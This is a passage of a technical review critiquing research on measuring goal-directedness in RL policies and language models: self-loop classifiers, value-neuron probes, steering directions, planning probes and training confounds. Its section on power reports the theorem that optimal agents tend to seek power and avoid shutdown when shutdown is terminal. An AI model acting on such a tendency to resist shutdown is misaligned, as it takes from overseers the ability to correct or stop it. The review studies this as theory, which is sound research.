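The neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. The raw inputs are difficult to classify because action numbers have no fixed meaning. Action 3 in state 5 might lead to state 7 in one MDP and to state 2 in the next, so a classifier has to look up each action in the transition table, which a weighted sum can't do. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifier needs a different architecture and suggest a graph neural network, which works directly on the states and the transitions between them. For the hand-made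 features, another possible explanation is that logistic regression already extracts nearly everything they contain. We'd have to know the best achievable accuracy to tell which explanation is right.

### Why optimal policies rarely stay put

These policies have no memory, so they take the same action every time they are in a given state. A policy that takes a self-loop once will therefore stay in that state forever, which is optimal only if staying yields at least as much reward as any alternative the policy could reach from there.

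Suppose staying in state A earns a reward of 0.8 per step and staying in state B earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and staying in B is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Moving from A to B is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 plus the reward for the crossing. The agent should leave A unless the reward for the crossing is below −0.1.

A simplified version of the experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Let γ approach 1, let the agent be able to get from any state to any other, give each state exactly one self-loop, and put a random reward on every transition. An optimal policy then has at most one self-loop, because two would have to pay exactly the same. (This is also why "stay" scored 0 in the two rooms.) A random policy takes the self-loop in each state with probability 1/4, so it has 2.5 self-loops on average. The probability that it has at most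 one is

$$0.75^{10} + 10 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^{9} \approx 0.24$$

A classifier that labels a policy a reward maximiser whenever it has at most one self-loop would correctly label every optimal policy and roughly 76% of random ones, an overall accuracy of 88%. The figure doesn't carry over exactly to the real experiment, where the discount factor was lower and the MDPs were less tidy. But the example shows that a classifier can be very accurate without any information about where a policy is heading.

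### Power and open options

Xu and Rivera chose these features because of a theory about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study what optimal policies do for most reward functions, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, a discount factor γ and a distribution of reward functions R, their measure is

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

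V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it receives the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it can pick the better of two rewards, and POWER rises to 2/3. If the second state instead sends the agent straight back to the first, the agent can collect the second state's reward at most every other step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

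One of the theorems concerns a choice between two actions, left and right. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of all the options on the left, with different states in the same arrangement, and that the agent has no other way to reach any of these states. Swapping the rewards of matching states then pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour right as left, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. The theorem holds for any discount factor, but it needs an exact copy, and a randomly generated MDP will rarely contain one.

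Another theorem makes weaker assumptions about the environment but applies only to agents that maximise average reward (γ = 1). These agents tend to end up in larger sets of loops rather than smaller ones. So if an agent can reach several states with self-loops, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Agents will therefore tend to avoid shutdown if it is a terminal state, since they can't go anywhere else afterwards. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

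This result is narrower than "optimal policies avoid self-loops". Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room that will tend not to idle in one particular spot. It may still pass through that spot, and it may well idle somewhere else. They attach rewards to states rather than transitions, so if every state has a self-loop, the highest average reward always comes from going to the most rewarding state within reach and staying there. Every agent that maximises average reward in this setting ends up in a self-loop, but its policy contains few of them because most of the other states are only steps on the way. A low count of self-loops therefore doesn't show that an agent keeps its options open, since it may walk straight to one state and never leave.

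Optimal policies also don't always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, which a few very good outcomes can raise, whereas counting the reward functions that favour an action is more like taking a median.

Xu and Rivera say that their features "indicate power-seeking and agency in toy settings". The theorems support this claim only loosely, given their conditions. The experiment shows more directly that optimal policies in these MDPs move around more than random ones.

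### Where the difference fades

Xu and Rivera attribute their classifiers' failure to separate USS from URS to inadequate features and architectures, but the sampling may be equally responsible. USS rewards between one and 40 of the 40 transitions, with each number equally likely, so on average about half have a reward. That isn't very sparse, and staying put is usually a poor choice under either method. Sparsity was supposed to represent the simplicity of a goal, but the features that detect reward maximisation here don't measure how simple the goal is.

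The difference between optimal and random policies also shrank when Xu and Rivera changed the environments. Classifiers were harder to train in the variant with random outcomes, where the distribution of optimal policies was roughly uniform, and sparser rewards did not make it less uniform. A likely reason is that if every action sends the agent to a random state, its choice has little effect on its future. The immediate reward then mostly determines which action is optimal, and random rewards make each action optimal equally often.

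In another variant, where each action led to one fixed but randomly chosen state and self-loops weren't guaranteed, Xu and Rivera found "a similar, if slightly weaker, result". Randomness in the outcomes can't explain this case, so much of the difference in the main experiment seems to come from the self-loops built into it.

However, the claim of uniformity rests on low counts, which could also occur if the two classes were easy to separate. In the simplified problem above, about 24% of the roughly one million policies have at most one self-loop. If the optimal policies were spread evenly over that 24%, the most common one would typically appear only three times in 10,000 draws, yet a classifier that counted self-loops would be 88% accurate. The difficulty of training classifiers is better evidence that the two classes had become similar.

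### Staying put as a goal

All of these features describe the action table and the environment around it. The policies have no internals, so the experiment can't support the "internal" part of the original claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It classes Xu and Rivera's work as a "mechanistic" approach, one that assumes goals correspond to distinct states of a model. That description fits their language-model experiments much better than this one.

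Xu and Rivera also picked the features by hand because they already expected optimal policies to have them. Their ranking therefore compares only a few candidates, and another trait might separate the classes better or be closer to what we mean by a goal. It is also easy to construct a policy that has the right features but pursues nothing. If we choose at random among the actions that leave each state, the policy has no self-loops, so the counting rule will always label it a reward maximiser.

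Avoiding self-loops is arguably part of goal-directedness. If the goal is to be in state X, an optimal policy stays in X and heads for X from every other state, so the agent returns if something pushes it out. A policy with self-loops in other states would get stuck in them, and reaching the same outcome from many starting points is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

The goal of staying wherever one is, like that of a guard ordered to hold any assigned post, is harder to accommodate. A reward of 1 for every self-loop captures this goal, and the policy that achieves it perfectly has ten self-loops. That policy's exact score in the simplified problem is 0, so the classifier's low rating follows from the definition and is not a mistake, even though choosing actions at random would produce the policy only about once in a million tries.

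A machine with a flat battery behaves in just the same way, and we don't seem to need a goal to explain it. The "devices" of Orseau and colleagues are meant to cover this sort of case. But whether we can do without a goal depends on how simple the mechanism is, and comparing a policy with random choices doesn't measure that.

The effect of self-loops also depends on where the rewards are. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* includes a sampling method that rewards only terminal states, so a good policy heads for a state where it can stop. In the taxi game, where the rewards are on states, Xu and Rivera expect near-optimal policies to tend to stay in high-reward states. Having few self-loops therefore looks mostly like a by-product of environments where there is nearly always a better state to move to. A classifier trained only in such environments could give a low score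 to an agent that is meant to hold its position, even if the agent did this well.

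## Reward and goal information inside neural networks

In the ten-state problems, a classifier could only look for traits of reward maximisation in lists of actions. A neural policy also has activations, and several things in them might count as an internal feature of reward maximisation. The network might encode what earns reward, such as the position of a goal square. It might encode *value*, the reward it can expect from its current situation onwards. It might encode a plan, or compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

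A network may not use the reward or goal information found inside it. Even if it does, we may still not know what goal, if any, explains its behaviour.

### A probe for expected success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Guowei Xu (not the Xu of Xu and Rivera), Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value information in language models, mostly on mathematics problems. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value at any point in the text is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. Their probe is a two-layer network that estimates this probability from the activations of one layer of the language model.

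They train the probe by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the next one. Write $V(s_t)$ for the estimate after $t$ tokens, $T$ for the length of the response and $r$ for the final reward. The errors are

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t \le T, \qquad \delta_{T+1} = r - V(s_T)$$

and the loss is the sum of their squares, averaged over many responses. The discount factor γ is 0.99999, which is practically 1. Suppose the estimates are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the answer turns out to be wrong. The errors are 0.1, −0.5 and −0.2, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.30. Only the last error involves the real outcome, which influences the earlier estimates through the chain. The alternative is to fit every estimate directly to the outcome, but Xu and colleagues point out that a probe trained that way can rely on fixed properties of the question.

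As written, this loss isn't lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose a coin flip halfway through decides whether the answer will be right. The true probabilities are 0.5 before the flip and 1 or 0 after it, and their average loss is 0.25. Changing the estimates after the flip to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the average loss to 0.125, because the loss penalises even correct changes in the estimate. The usual fix is to treat the later estimate as a fixed target while adjusting the earlier one, but the published formula doesn't include this step. The omission probably matters little here, since the estimates are still in the right order and the evaluation depends only on order.

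That evaluation uses the AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to solve has a higher estimate than one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers take the estimate before the model has written any of its answer, when the probe has only the question to use, so it may again be picking up fixed properties of the question. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe averages 0.67, while the length of the question alone averages 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length is the better predictor on both sets. The probe's figures also come from the best setting in each case, which favors the probe. At the end of the response the AUC is mostly above 0.8, but by then the model has a whole solution to draw on.

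To locate the information, the researchers rank the *neurons* (the individual numbers in a layer's activations) by the total absolute size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and drop those with the smallest totals. The AUC hardly changes even when less than 1% of the neurons remain, so a few dozen numbers per layer are enough for the prediction. The researchers call these remaining neurons *value neurons*. The other 99% may contain the same information, but finding out would require training a new probe without the value neurons.

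A related probe predicts sudden changes in value from one paragraph to the next. The researchers used it to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph. Average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when continuations were chosen at random. This shows that the decoded information is useful for selecting continuations, but not whether the model uses it when writing on its own.

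### What happens without the value neurons

The main test of whether a network uses this information is an *ablation*, which disables part of the network and measures what it can no longer do. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The intact model solves 75.2% of MATH500. It averages 20.3% when the value neurons in layer 2, 3, 4 or 5 are zeroed, and 74.6% when the same number of random neurons are zeroed instead. They also trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token, and zeroing the neurons that mattered most to that probe did not lower the score (76.4%).

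This is good evidence that the model needs these neurons for something. But in layer 5, the ablation brings accuracy down to 1.2%. A model that gets almost everything wrong may have lost its estimate of success, or it may have lost the ability to write coherently. To distinguish between these, the researchers compared reasoning with factual recall, using the value neurons of layer 2:

| Test | What it requires | Intact | Value neurons at zero |
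|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Factual recall survived the ablation in layer 2, but that is where the ablation did the least damage to mathematics, so we don't know if recall would also survive it in layer 5. The tests also differ in how much the model has to write. If the ablation only made the model slightly more error-prone, with a 0.2% chance at every token of an error that ruins the answer, the model would have a 98% chance of getting through a 10-token answer but only a 37% chance of getting through 500 tokens. A small, general increase in errors could therefore produce much the same table. A long task that needs no judgement of success, such as copying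 out a page, would be a better comparison than short factual questions.

Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of responses may not pick the same neurons, and the neurons they pick overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The overlap matters because zeroing a large activation disturbs a network far more than zeroing a small one, and a random 1% of neurons will include few with large activations. Further controls in layer 2 targeted four kinds of component with unusually large activations or influence. The most damaging of these lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Large activations therefore seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, though none of these controls pairs each value neuron with one of similar activation size.

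The value neurons don't seem to originate in reinforcement learning either. The researchers repeated the search in the base model, before any training on rewards, and compared its top 1% of neurons with those of two models later trained from it by reinforcement learning. In each case the overlap works out at roughly 44% of the neurons, compared with about 1% by chance. If most of what the probe detects was there beforehand, finding it in a network is weak evidence that the network learned to maximise reward.

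### Why predicting success isn't pursuing it

Even if the value neurons estimate the model's success, as their name suggests, the model could have this estimate without pursuing success.

Information about value inside a network doesn't by itself show that the network maximises reward, because every policy has a value under every reward function, even a randomly generated policy. In the two-room problem, suppose the policy is "stay", the reward is 1 for every step that ends in room 1, and γ = 0.5. The policy's value is then 2 in room 1 and 0 in room 0. If we stored these values alongside the policy's two instructions, a probe would decode them perfectly, but the policy would still stay in room 0 forever if it started there. For value estimates to be part of pursuing reward, the network would have to estimate the value of each available action and tend to take the action with the highest estimate.

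The mathematics that Xu and colleagues give as motivation leads to the same conclusion. They consider an idealised agent that favours better actions without always taking the best one, for which

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of starting with action $a$ in state $s$, $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state, and τ sets how random the choice is. They offer this only as intuition for why a capable policy might contain information about value. But the policy depends only on the difference between the two values. If every action in a state becomes worth 0.1 more, $V^*$ also rises by 0.1 and the policy stays the same. So even a perfect reward maximiser doesn't need $V^*$ if it compares its actions correctly.

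An experiment on Qwen3-8B shows that reward information and goal information can differ. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. For the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the criterion, they averaged the model's activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfies it, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. They call the resulting direction in activation space the value axis.

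They then tested the direction by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs. On competition mathematics, steering upwards makes the model more likely to write that its work is correct and less likely to backtrack, and steering downwards has the opposite effects. This is decent evidence that something like an estimate of success influences whether the model carries on or tries something else.

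The same estimate doesn't seem to control which option the model prefers. Jiang and colleagues gave the model a list of items and steered the estimate upwards for one of them within the prompt, but the model did not choose that item more often. It chose the item most often, about 38% of the time, with hardly any steering, and less often as the steering got stronger in either direction. They also fine-tuned 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The copies then chose that word 88% of the time. The word had the highest estimated value of the options in only 36% of trials, up from 21% before fine-tuning, so most of the preference must be stored in some other form.

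A second direction, built by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, did affect choices. Steering an item along it raised the selection rate modestly, from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers interpret this direction as a general sense of how good something is, which is closer to what pursuing reward would require.

Both directions depend on how the researchers built them. The value axis always contrasts later tokens with earlier ones in the same paragraph, so part of it may encode position. The words it promotes most include "again", "also" and "next time". Position alone wouldn't easily explain the effects on confidence and backtracking. Jiang and colleagues accept that the axis may contain some by-products of its construction.

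*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers trained several language models in mazes whose symbols had no obvious good or bad associations. They extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, and found them nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction made the models backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty, even on tasks unrelated to mazes. The same effects appeared in models without the maze training, and they largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

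This is discouraging for a classifier like the one Xu and Rivera trained on LLaMA-2 activations. A reward-related feature can exist in both of the classes that the classifier is supposed to separate, so its presence alone wouldn't tell them apart. The feature might still help if reward training changes how strongly it is active, or in which situations.

### A map and a plan in a language model

Arghal and colleagues probed the activations of GPT-OSS-20B for the goal, and for plans to reach it, as the model navigated text grids. They take the linear probe's poor results as a sign that the network encodes the map non-linearly, but the probe's design makes this doubtful. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the cell's coordinates, and the first is the same for every cell in a grid. The odds of "goal" against "open floor" must therefore rise towards the same side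 of every grid, wherever the goal is, so the probe can't locate the goal however clearly the network encodes it. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

The non-linear probe locates the agent and the goal only roughly. On average, its best guess is less than two cells from the true position, even on 15-by-15 grids. Its overall accuracy is 75% on activations from before the model's written reasoning and 60% on activations from after it.

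If the model acts on this map, its moves should make sense on the map, including the moves that are wrong on the real grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map explains the moves less well. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this comes from reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. However, with enough candidate pairs, almost any move is optimal for at least one of them, and the real grid had only one pair. The model can also read the exact grid from its prompt at every step, so it may not need the blurred map to choose its moves.

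They next trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the activations of three tokens. The decoder outputs all ten moves at once, so it can't use its first guesses to make the later ones more plausible. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Over longer stretches, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. From those, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

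A decoder this flexible might be solving the maze itself, so Arghal and colleagues compared versions with one, two and four layers. They argue that larger versions would consistently do better if the decoder were doing the navigation, and the four-layer version didn't. This is some evidence against that explanation, although a larger decoder can also do worse because it overfits its 3,000 training runs. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, because a decoder given the rough positions of the agent and the goal could output "right, right, right, down" even if the network hadn't planned anything.

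The patching experiments tested whether the model uses the information the probes find. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differ in where the agent or the goal is, and kept the pairs where no move is optimal on both grids and the model chooses well on each. They then copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, using the tokens that spell out the grid, the changed cells alone, or the boundary tokens before or after the reasoning. The chosen move didn't change in any of the 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it. In a control where the right move was the same on both grids, the model's choice stayed the same in all 144 patched runs, so the procedure wasn't simply breaking the model.

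They infer that the information is spread over many layers. This is plausible because, by the time a patch takes effect at layer 15, later tokens have already received information about the original grid through the layers below. The written reasoning may also contain the original move, and the model can take the move from that text if it is left in place. But part of the null result was nearly certain in advance. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last or second-to-last, and a change made there at an earlier token has almost no way of reaching the token where the model gives its answer.

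### A plan that researchers could rewrite

The evidence that a network uses this information is much stronger in a smaller system. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8-by-8 board. A box pushed into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent is a recurrent network, so it keeps an internal memory from step to step, but it has no built-in planning procedure.

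The researchers used linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The agent's memory has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A probe that saw only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer predicted the answers far better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. With 160 weights, it is also much too small to solve the puzzle. The raw-board probe saw only its own square, so the comparison mainly shows that the agent has brought information from the rest of the board to that square. Across the whole board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

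The decoded routes also behave as a plan would. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes became more accurate as it kept computing. During training, the probes began to work at about the same time as extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles.

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. A linear probe has a weight vector for each possible answer. They added the vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

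| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route: probe vectors | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe vectors | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. Their success rate varied widely between sets. The probe vectors still did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes decode.

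These interventions changed the agent's route but not its destination. The agent still delivered the boxes, which is consistent with it having the goal of solving the puzzle and using the plan as a means, but also with it carrying out whatever route is in its memory. One test would be to change the agent's internal record of a target's location and see whether it works out a new route to the false location.

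### General damage and spare copies

The Sokoban result is more convincing evidence than the ablation of value neurons that a network uses the information it encodes, although the ablation had a larger effect than its random control. Very few kinds of damage would make an agent solve a puzzle by one particular longer route, whereas many would lower a mathematics score. An intervention is most informative when researchers predict a specific new behaviour and the network remains competent enough to produce it.

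Setting neurons to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing each activation with its average, or with its value from another input, usually disrupts the network less. If the value neurons encode expected success, copying their activations from an easy problem into a hard one should make the model more confident and less likely to check its work, without ruining its arithmetic. That would be a better test of what these neurons do than the drop from 75.2% to 20.3%.

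The opposite error is to conclude that a network doesn't use some information because changing one copy of it had no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues, for instance, cut off the heads that carried the sub-goal in their coding model, but the model had other ways of getting it. Changing more of the network at once could reach other copies, but patching every layer at the grid tokens is little different from changing the prompt. In the Sokoban agent, each square has its own place in the memory, and the researchers could repeat the change at every step, whereas a language model has no such obvious place to intervene.

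Even a successful intervention on a map or a plan may not identify the goal. Arghal and colleagues also tested grids that contained a key but no door for it to open. The model's instructions were to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It reached the square in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe for the goal square might have worked well in those runs, but it would not have shown why the model was heading for the key.

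## What else a goal-directedness classifier might measure

A goal-directedness classifier learns from labels that record only how each policy was made, so it can lower its loss by using any difference between the two batches of training policies, whether or not that difference involves goals. Suppose a researcher makes one batch with a learning program that outputs "go south" whenever it has no information about a state, and the other by picking actions at random. The classifier can then separate the batches almost perfectly by counting how often each policy goes south, without measuring goal-directedness at all.

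### What counts as a confound

A variable is a confound for such a classifier if it meets three conditions:

1. Its distribution differs between the two classes, and would differ again in a new batch produced the same way.
2. The classifier can compute it, at least roughly, from its inputs.
3. It isn't part of the property of interest, so one could change it while the property stayed the same.

The first condition rules out noise and overfitting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A rule that labels any picture with a white pixel a star fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. Memorising the training pictures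 works on those pictures but fails on new ones. A rule based on location, which a standard network learned, also works on new pictures with the shapes in the same positions, but it does no better than guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere. Only a rule based on shape works in all these cases.

We can sort the features of a policy in the same way:

| Kind of feature | Example | Works on training policies | Works on new policies from the same source | Works when the feature and the property come apart |
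|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The action in one arbitrary state | No | No | No |
| Overfitting | The complete action list of one training policy | Yes | No | No |
| Confound | The learning program's default action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Component of the property | Heading for the same place from many starting points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Xu and Rivera write that classifiers might "overfit" to a confound. The word is slightly misleading, because ordinary overfitting raises the loss on held-out policies and relying on a confound doesn't.

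The third condition requires a judgement about what the property is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is irrelevant if we want to classify birds by their characteristics, but it is the right feature to use for classifying them by habitat. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. People disagree even more about what goal-directedness consists of, so some variables, such as how often a policy stays put, will be confounds on one view and part of goal-directedness on another.

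Waterbirds live near water, so the correlation between the birds and water backgrounds would survive in a perfect sample of photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls this kind of correlation world-induced. If one photographer signed only the pictures of waterbirds, the signature would be a sampling-induced clue. Goal-directedness classifiers can pick up both kinds. In the ten-state problems, optimal policies have few self-loops however carefully we sample them, so a classifier that counts self-loops is estimating the score G correctly, even if G isn't quite what we mean by pursuing a goal. The "go south" default, which is sampling-induced, is worse because it distorts the estimate of G as well.

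(In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, such as a bird's characteristics, which determine both its habitat and its label. Xu and Rivera's "confounding variables" are confounds in the looser sense that is common in machine learning.)

### Q-learning and the taxi game

Confounds caused by sampling become a serious problem when an environment is too large to solve exactly and researchers have to train policies instead. The main example is a small video game.

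In *Taxi*, as described on the Farama Foundation's page, a taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls, picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares and delivers them to another. Actions 0 to 3 move it south, north, east and west, action 4 picks the passenger up and action 5 drops them off. The reward is +20 for a delivery, which ends the episode, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for every other step. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (which may be inside the taxi) and the destination, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. A deterministic policy lists one action for each of these 500 states, although only 404 of them can occur in play.

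Xu and Rivera trained their policies by Q-learning. The method keeps a table, the Q-table, with a row for every state and a column for every action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, which earns a reward r and leads to a state s′, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

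The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount factor γ was 0.99. Suppose an entry is 0, the step's reward is 0.5, and the best entry in the next row is 2. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48, and the entry moves 1% of the way to it, becoming 0.0248. The program starts by acting at random and gradually does so less often, reaching 1% of the time by the halfway point. The finished policy takes the action with the highest entry in each row.

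Xu and Rivera trained 50 Q-tables on dense (URS) rewards, which give every state a random reward, and 50 on sparse (USS) rewards, which give 1% of states a random reward and the rest a tiny one. They trained each table for 10,000 episodes. They then trained graph neural networks to tell which kind of reward had produced a policy, and combined the better networks into an ensemble. They also trained classifiers to separate URS policies from uniformly random (UPS) policies.

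They tried the classifiers on three sets of test policies:

- Ordinary policies came from Q-learning on the game's own reward.
- Tree-search policies came from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many sequences of actions and spends more simulations on the promising ones. Xu and Rivera derived these from the ordinary Q-tables.
- Policies with less staying were ordinary policies in which, for every state where the policy stays put, a coin flip decided whether to substitute an action that moves. With rewards on states, a near-optimal policy should stay in high-reward states, so this change ought to make a policy less goal-directed.

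The classifiers rated the ordinary policies as strongly URS and the tree-search policies roughly the same, but with less confidence. They rated the policies that stayed less often as even more strongly URS than the ordinary ones, which Xu and Rivera found surprising. A URS rating is at the high end of the scale for a URS/UPS classifier but at the low end for a USS/URS classifier.

Taxi policies look as if they were trained on dense rewards, even though the game rewards only deliveries. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a delivery happens once per episode, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can go round in a loop and collect the same reward repeatedly. This explains why taxi policies don't resemble USS policies. But policies trained on dense rewards can loop too, so it doesn't really explain why taxi policies resemble them.

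### What training adds to a policy

The definition of G supposes that we draw evenly from the optimal or near-optimal policies for each reward function. A training program doesn't do this. What it samples from is

$$P_{\text{trained}}(\pi \mid \text{URS}) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[P(\text{training on } R \text{ produces } \pi)\right]$$

and the probability in the brackets depends on the algorithm, how long it runs and where it starts. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, had already warned that a search procedure with inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) makes even sampling difficult.

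For example, training never updates the table rows for the 96 taxi states that never occur in play. If the table starts at zero and ties go to the first action, both of which are common defaults, every trained policy will choose "south" in all 96 states. A random policy will choose it in about 16. A URS/UPS classifier could then be right almost every time without using the other 404 states. Starting with a random table removes this particular clue.

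A similar problem may have affected the URS/UPS tests. Xu and Rivera trained the ordinary taxi policies for these tests for only ten episodes, to avoid numerical problems. Ten episodes of at most 200 steps allow no more than 2,000 updates to a table of 3,000 entries, so a large part of each policy must come from the starting values. The policies still received strongly URS ratings, which mean highly goal-directed on this scale, even though they are unlikely to have learned to pursue much of anything.

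Comparing USS with URS avoids the worst of this, because both classes go through the same training and share its defaults. An earlier account of the taxi experiments, posted in April 2024, gives this as the reason for comparing two trained classes. But the effects cancel only if training affects both classes in the same way, and sparse rewards give the program much less to learn from. The destination never changes during an episode, so the 500 states form four separate groups. With five rewarded states, about half of which have negative rewards, a given group has a (7/8)⁵ chance, or about one half, of containing no sizeable positive reward. So for about half of the destinations, a sparse policy has no sizeable positive reward to pursue. Its actions there depend on the penalties it avoids, the tiny rewards, and perhaps accidents of exploration. A classifier could learn to recognise that pattern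 instead of the pursuit of a few important states.

### Amount of training

Xu and Rivera's main worry was that a classifier might measure "how much" a policy had been trained. To counter this, they included tree-search policies in both training classes in half of the data. A trace that only Q-learning leaves doesn't help the classifier on that half.

This helps, but a classifier can still lower its loss by using such a trace. Suppose some by-product of Q-learning perfectly separates sparse from dense training, and the tree-search policies lack it. A classifier that uses the by-product where it can, and outputs 0.5 elsewhere, will be right 75% of the time. Its average log loss will be half of 0.693, or about 0.35, well below the 0.6 that Xu and Rivera required for a place in the ensemble. The countermeasure also makes the tree-search test less demanding, because the classifiers have already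 trained on such policies.

Xu and Rivera tested this confound directly by varying the number of training episodes for ordinary taxi policies, typically around 200 in one run and 20,000 in another. The USS/URS ratings stayed near zero throughout, meaning the classifier firmly rated the policies as URS. They found this encouraging because it suggests that a classifier trained on briefly trained policies can also rate policies trained for much longer.

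The classifier gave a novice driver and an experienced one nearly the same score, which is decent evidence that the rating doesn't simply follow training time. However, a rating already near zero has no room to fall. The scores were also close even though the experienced driver should be much more consistent in getting passengers to their destinations. In the April version of the experiment, the rating did depend on training time and began to decline after about 10,000 episodes.

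### The size of the Q-values

The Q-tables from sparse rewards had much smaller entries than those from dense rewards, so a classifier could easily use the size of the entries to tell them apart. That would be a poor clue to goal-directedness, because the size depends on the units of the reward and the score G does not. Dividing every reward by a million shrinks every Q-value by the same factor but leaves the best action in each state unchanged.

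Xu and Rivera therefore gave the classifiers only the actions, not the table. This is the most secure of their countermeasures, because a classifier can't use a number that it doesn't have and can't reconstruct. The actions may still carry some trace of reward strength if weak rewards also change which action ranks highest, for instance where the program hasn't explored enough to rank the actions reliably.

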